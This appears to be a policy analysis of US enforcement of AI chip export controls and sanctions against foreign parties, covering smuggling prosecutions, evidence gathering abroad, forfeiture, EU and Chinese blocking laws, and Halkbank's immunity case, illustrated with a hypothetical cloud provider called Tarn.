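The American cases over AI servers suggest that extradition matters less than whether the defendant travels. In March 2026 prosecutors charged two citizens of Taiwan and an American co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, according to the Department of Justice. Agents arrested one of the Taiwanese defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, who appeared in court in California. The other, Ruei-Tsang Chang, became a fugitive. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had still not appeared in court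 in October.

A week after announcing those charges, prosecutors announced charges against a man from Hong Kong and two Americans. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* dates the Hong Kong man's arrest to 22 March, and he was in a California court the next day. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a further case in October against one California resident.

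Two earlier cases make the pattern clearer. In November 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports the arrests of a Chinese citizen in New York and a Canadian citizen in Virginia, where the Canadian ran the subsidiary of a Beijing company.

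| Announced | Defendants known to be foreign | Arrested | At large |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| March 2026 (Super Micro co-founder's case) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| March 2026 (Hong Kong defendant's case) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 1 |

None of the six arrests appears to have needed an extradition. The men lived in the United States, worked there or were there when agents arrested them. Agents also arrested the two main figures in the Halkbank scheme in the United States, the gold trader Reza Zarrab in Miami in 2016 and the banker Mehmet Hakan Atilla in New York in 2017.

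Six out of seven probably overstates how often American authorities catch foreigners. Prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed until a suspect travels, so the public count may leave out people they are still waiting for. In the case of the Russian hosting firm Media Land, they kept the indictment sealed for a year and a half. Prosecutors may also prefer to charge people they can reach. The Super Micro indictment names no executive of the Southeast Asian company that bought the servers, although prosecutors say some of its executives took part.

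A case moves much faster once the defendant is arrested. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), less than seven months after his arrest. Chang can't be tried in the United States until he comes or is sent there, and no treaty obliges Taiwan to send him. Taiwan could prosecute him itself, as it has nine other people over AI servers.

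### Getting evidence from another country

Even with a manager in custody, prosecutors would have to prove what he knew about the developer. The contract, emails and usage records are in Tarn's offices. Prosecutors would normally use a mutual legal assistance treaty to ask the other country's police to collect this evidence under their own law, which often takes months. If Tarn deletes its usage records after 90 days, they may be gone before anyone asks for them.

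The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud firm, shows how difficult this can be even between friendly governments. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said the country's police had been investigating the company since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. On the day American agents visited in June 2025, the police took the chief executive's passport because she did not live in Singapore.

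The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, so the police needed records from other countries. They asked American authorities several times for help getting information from Super Micro, but the ministry says they received little. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to charge the former chief executive over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role at the company and returned her passport. She left that day, and they barred her from coming back.

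For eight months, a woman who had led a cloud firm under American investigation could not leave Singapore, which has an extradition treaty with the United States. The treaty was of little use because American prosecutors had not charged her. Six other people under investigation had not been in Singapore since February 2025. Five days after Singapore complained, the Department of Justice issued a statement that did not respond to the complaint. The two governments have agreed to keep discussing the case, and Megaspeed says that its business is lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

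American investigators can get foreign evidence without asking another government, for example by searching a traveler's devices at the border. When one of the American defendants in the Hong Kong man's case flew from Rome to Newark in February 2026, officers at the airport took the defendant's phone and laptop. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, the phone held a group chat among all three defendants. Agents could take a Tarn manager's phone in the same way if he flew to a conference in California, even if they had too little evidence to arrest him.

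Investigators can also demand records from a foreign company that needs something from the United States, such as access to American banks. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records about a company suspected of working for North Korea. One of the banks had no American branch, only correspondent accounts at American banks. Prosecutors could similarly press Tarn's bank to show who paid Tarn, but they could not press Tarn itself if it had no American presence.

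### Collecting a penalty

Courts generally don't enforce another country's penalties. If OFAC imposed the maximum civil penalty of $5.76 million for Tarn's $2.88 million invoice, it could not ask a court in Tarn's country to collect the money. It would have to find property that American authorities could reach or persuade Tarn to settle. A company like Adani has good reason to settle because it wants access to American banks and investors, but a small cloud firm with only local customers may not.

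Prosecutors can also bring a civil forfeiture case against property connected to a crime, which doesn't require an arrest. If a foreign bank holds forfeitable money and has an account in the United States, a special provision allows prosecutors to seize the same amount from that account.

Suppose Tarn received the $2.88 million in a criminal sanctions scheme and deposited it at its local bank. American agents could, with a court's permission, seize $2.88 million from that bank's account in New York. The bank would then probably deduct the money from Tarn's account without an order from a local court. This works only if the money is forfeitable, so it would not help prosecutors if Tarn had been paid for a contract that broke no American law.

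Megaupload, a file-storage company registered in Hong Kong, is a useful comparison because it also rented computer capacity to the public. New Zealand police arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom, in January 2012 on American copyright and money-laundering charges. In 2016 a US federal appeals court upheld the forfeiture of assets in New Zealand and Hong Kong without letting Dotcom and his colleagues contest it, because they were staying out of the United States to avoid prosecution. A dissenting judge objected that the order was only advisory, since courts in New Zealand and Hong Kong would decide whether to carry it out. New Zealand's justice minister did not sign Dotcom's extradition order until August 2024, more than twelve years after the arrest.

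### The European blocking statute

Besides declining to help, Tarn's government could forbid Tarn to obey the United States. The European Union has had such a law, the blocking statute, since 1996. It forbids EU companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran, and lets them sue for losses those sanctions cause. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying the United States can ask the European Commission for an exemption.

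The leading case involved a company that, like Tarn, sold a digital service. Telekom Deutschland provided phone and internet connections to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank. In November 2018 the United States put the bank back under sanctions that could also be applied to foreign companies. Within two weeks Telekom, whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, canceled the contracts.

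Bank Melli sued in Germany, and the German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply the statute. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the court made several points that would matter to a cloud firm:

- The ban on compliance applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A company that drops a customer out of fear can break it.
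- A company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason.
- A court can cancel the termination and keep the contract in force, unless this would burden the company disproportionately. The court must weigh the company's likely losses, and may count it against the company that it never asked for an exemption.

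The last point weakens the statute considerably, because the companies most likely to obey the United States are those with the most to lose there, and so they have the best argument that continuing the contract would be disproportionate. Germany also fines companies at most €500,000 for breaking the statute, while a company that loses access to American banks may lose its business.

The blocking statute would protect very few of Tarn's possible contracts. It covers only the American laws on its list, which does not include the EAR's chip controls. A German provider could therefore refuse a Beijing developer because of the November 2026 rule without breaking the statute. Even on Iran, Europe and the United States disagree less than they did in 2018, because the EU restored many of its own sanctions in September 2025.

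### China's blocking order and Decree 835

China's newer laws are broader. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 835 against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction. The State Council adopted the decree on 7 April, then published it and put it into force on 13 April, according to CISTEC, a Japanese association that advises companies on export controls. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) uses the first date, and Reed Smith, a law firm, uses the second.

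Once Chinese authorities identify a foreign measure as improper under the decree, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Officials can order a company not to comply, and they can put foreigners who promote the measure or take part in it on a "Malicious Entity List". Those on the list may lose their visas, their assets in China and their right to trade there. A Chinese company harmed because someone obeyed the measure can sue for compensation. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, notes that the decree also covers those who carry out such measures outside China.

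China issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, under rules from 2021. The US Treasury had sanctioned five Chinese oil refineries that it accused of buying Iranian crude. The order forbids Chinese citizens and companies to recognize, enforce or comply with those sanctions. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes a "genuine two-way compliance conflict" for banks, insurers and other firms with operations in China. The 2021 rules allow fines for disobeying an order but don't specify how large they can be.

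Private lawsuits may worry companies more. Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled energy company, sent about $40 million through two American banks in 2023 to pay for oil. The payments never arrived, and the Treasury later sanctioned the intended recipient, a Hong Kong company. Haiyue itself was not under sanctions. In early 2026 it sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries for the money, and courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases. If Haiyue wins, an American bank could lose $40 million in China for complying with American law.

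China has also used Decree 835 to withhold evidence. On 15 May 2026 it forbade everyone in China to assist an EU subsidy investigation into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. On 19 August it declared other EU measures in subsidy investigations improper, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*. China used the decree even though neither case involved sanctions or a criminal charge, so it could presumably do the same if American prosecutors asked a company in Beijing for records about its training runs on Tarn's chips.

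### A cloud firm with business in both countries

Suppose Tarn has a data center in Malaysia and a sales company in Shanghai. The sales company rents 50 H100s to one of the five refineries, which uses them to plan production. Fifty H100s come to 791,200 TPP, less than 7 percent of the threshold in the November rule. That rule therefore doesn't require a license, but the refinery is on the Treasury's list.

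If Tarn keeps the contract, the Treasury could list Tarn for helping the refinery, and Tarn's bank might close its account. If the Shanghai company cancels because of the American sanctions, it breaks the Chinese order, and the refinery could sue it. Tarn might have its Malaysian headquarters cancel instead, but Chinese officials could then use Decree 835 to restrict the headquarters' business in China. They could also ask, as the European court did in Telekom's case, whether any commercial reason Tarn gave was the real one.

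Tarn's best course is to ask both governments for permission. The Treasury can license a transaction, and China's 2021 rules let a company apply for an exemption from a blocking order. If both refuse, Tarn will probably obey the government that can hurt it more. A provider that earns most of its revenue in China but buys all its chips from an American company may find it hard to judge which government that is.

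The conflict would be much larger if China declared the November rule itself improper. Every provider with a Chinese office would then risk Chinese penalties for refusing a large Chinese customer and American penalties for accepting it without a license. Some might close their Chinese offices, which would help the United States, but others might stop buying American chips.

A blocking law would not excuse Tarn in an American court, but it can make a prosecution harder to complete. Witnesses may refuse to talk, a bank may withhold records, and a government that has forbidden its companies to comply with a rule is unlikely to extradite someone for breaking it.

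### Whether a state-owned company can be immune

A government can also try to protect a provider by owning it. Halkbank belongs largely to Turkey's sovereign wealth fund, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Holds for the Government in Halkbank Remand*. When American prosecutors charged the bank in October 2019 over the scheme for which Atilla had gone to prison, it argued that a company owned by a foreign state is immune from prosecution.

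Halkbank relied first on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which protects foreign states and their companies from many lawsuits. In 2023 the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the act applies only to civil cases. The Court sent the case back to the Second Circuit to decide whether the bank was immune under the common law, the older rules that judges have developed.

The Second Circuit ruled against Halkbank in October 2024. Capers and El Koury (2025) explain in *The Second Circuit’s Halkbank III Decision* that the court distinguished commercial activity from governmental acts such as legislation, diplomacy and military matters. Halkbank argued it had acted for the government because Turkey had made it the only bank to hold Iran's oil money. The court found that moving money through front companies and ordinary banking channels was commercial, even if Turkey benefited.

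The court also deferred to the executive branch, treating the indictment as the government's decision that the bank was not immune. The Transnational Litigation Blog objects that complete deference would let the president decide both whom to prosecute and who is immune. It reads the ruling more narrowly, since the bank was not immune under the common law either and the court did not have to choose between the common law and the prosecutors' position.

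### How the Halkbank prosecution ended

In October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Halkbank's second appeal, which left prosecutors free to take the bank to trial, but they never did. Turkey's president had raised the case with President Trump at the White House in September, and Turkish officials had proposed a payment of about $100 million to end it, according to two sources in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail.

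The final terms were more generous. Under a deferred prosecution agreement of 6 March 2026, Halkbank paid nothing and admitted no crime. It promised to stay out of transactions that benefit Iran and to hire an outside expert to review its compliance. Bloomberg Law's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Berman questioned the agreement at a hearing on 11 March and noted objections from a group representing American terrorism victims. But American judges have very little power to reject such agreements.

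The expert finished the review in May. On 10 June prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charges permanently, and it agreed a week later. According to Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026), the government cited foreign policy and national security, including efforts to free hostages and end the conflict in Gaza. The agreement had resulted from talks with Turkey over a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas.

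Prosecutors accused Halkbank of secretly transferring $20 billion in restricted Iranian funds. The bank denied the charges and settled without paying anything. Two months later, Adani agreed to pay $275 million over payments totaling $192 million, although OFAC accused it only of recklessness. The cases differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that a state's diplomatic value can matter more to the outcome than the size of the alleged offense.

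### Data centers owned by states or sovereign funds

Tarn would probably not become immune from prosecution just because a sovereign fund bought it. Renting chips to a developer for a fee is an ordinary commercial activity, and the Second Circuit refused immunity to Halkbank, which a sovereign fund largely owned. An order from Tarn's government to accept the developer might not help either, since Halkbank unsuccessfully made a similar argument about its role in holding Iran's money.

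But if a defense ministry ran the chips itself and trained a model for its own army, the work would look like a governmental act. American prosecutors told the Second Circuit that they would not charge Turkey itself, and they would probably treat another country's ministry the same way.

Many cases would fall between these two. A state-owned provider might rent half its chips to businesses and use the other half for the intelligence services. Capers and El Koury expect difficult questions about technology companies and sovereign funds that do both commercial and public work. Prosecutors would do best to base their charge on a paid contract with an outside developer. If the developer also belonged to the state and the model was for the army, the provider would have a much stronger claim to immunity.

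State ownership might protect a provider's money better than it protects the provider from prosecution. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 applies to civil cases, so a state-owned provider, unlike a private firm, could invoke it against civil forfeiture. The provider might still lose, because the act makes exceptions for commercial property.

The larger obstacle is political. A government that wants a model badly enough to build a data center for it can offer the United States something in return for dropping a case, such as help in a war or a large investment. Some Gulf sovereign funds have put money into both data centers and American AI companies, so a prosecution would also hurt American interests. A provider with that kind of owner might reasonably doubt that the United States would still threaten to prosecute after the next round of negotiations.

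The provider's managers would have more reason to worry than the provider itself. By the time Halkbank's case ended without a fine, Atilla, its former deputy general manager, had already served his prison sentence.
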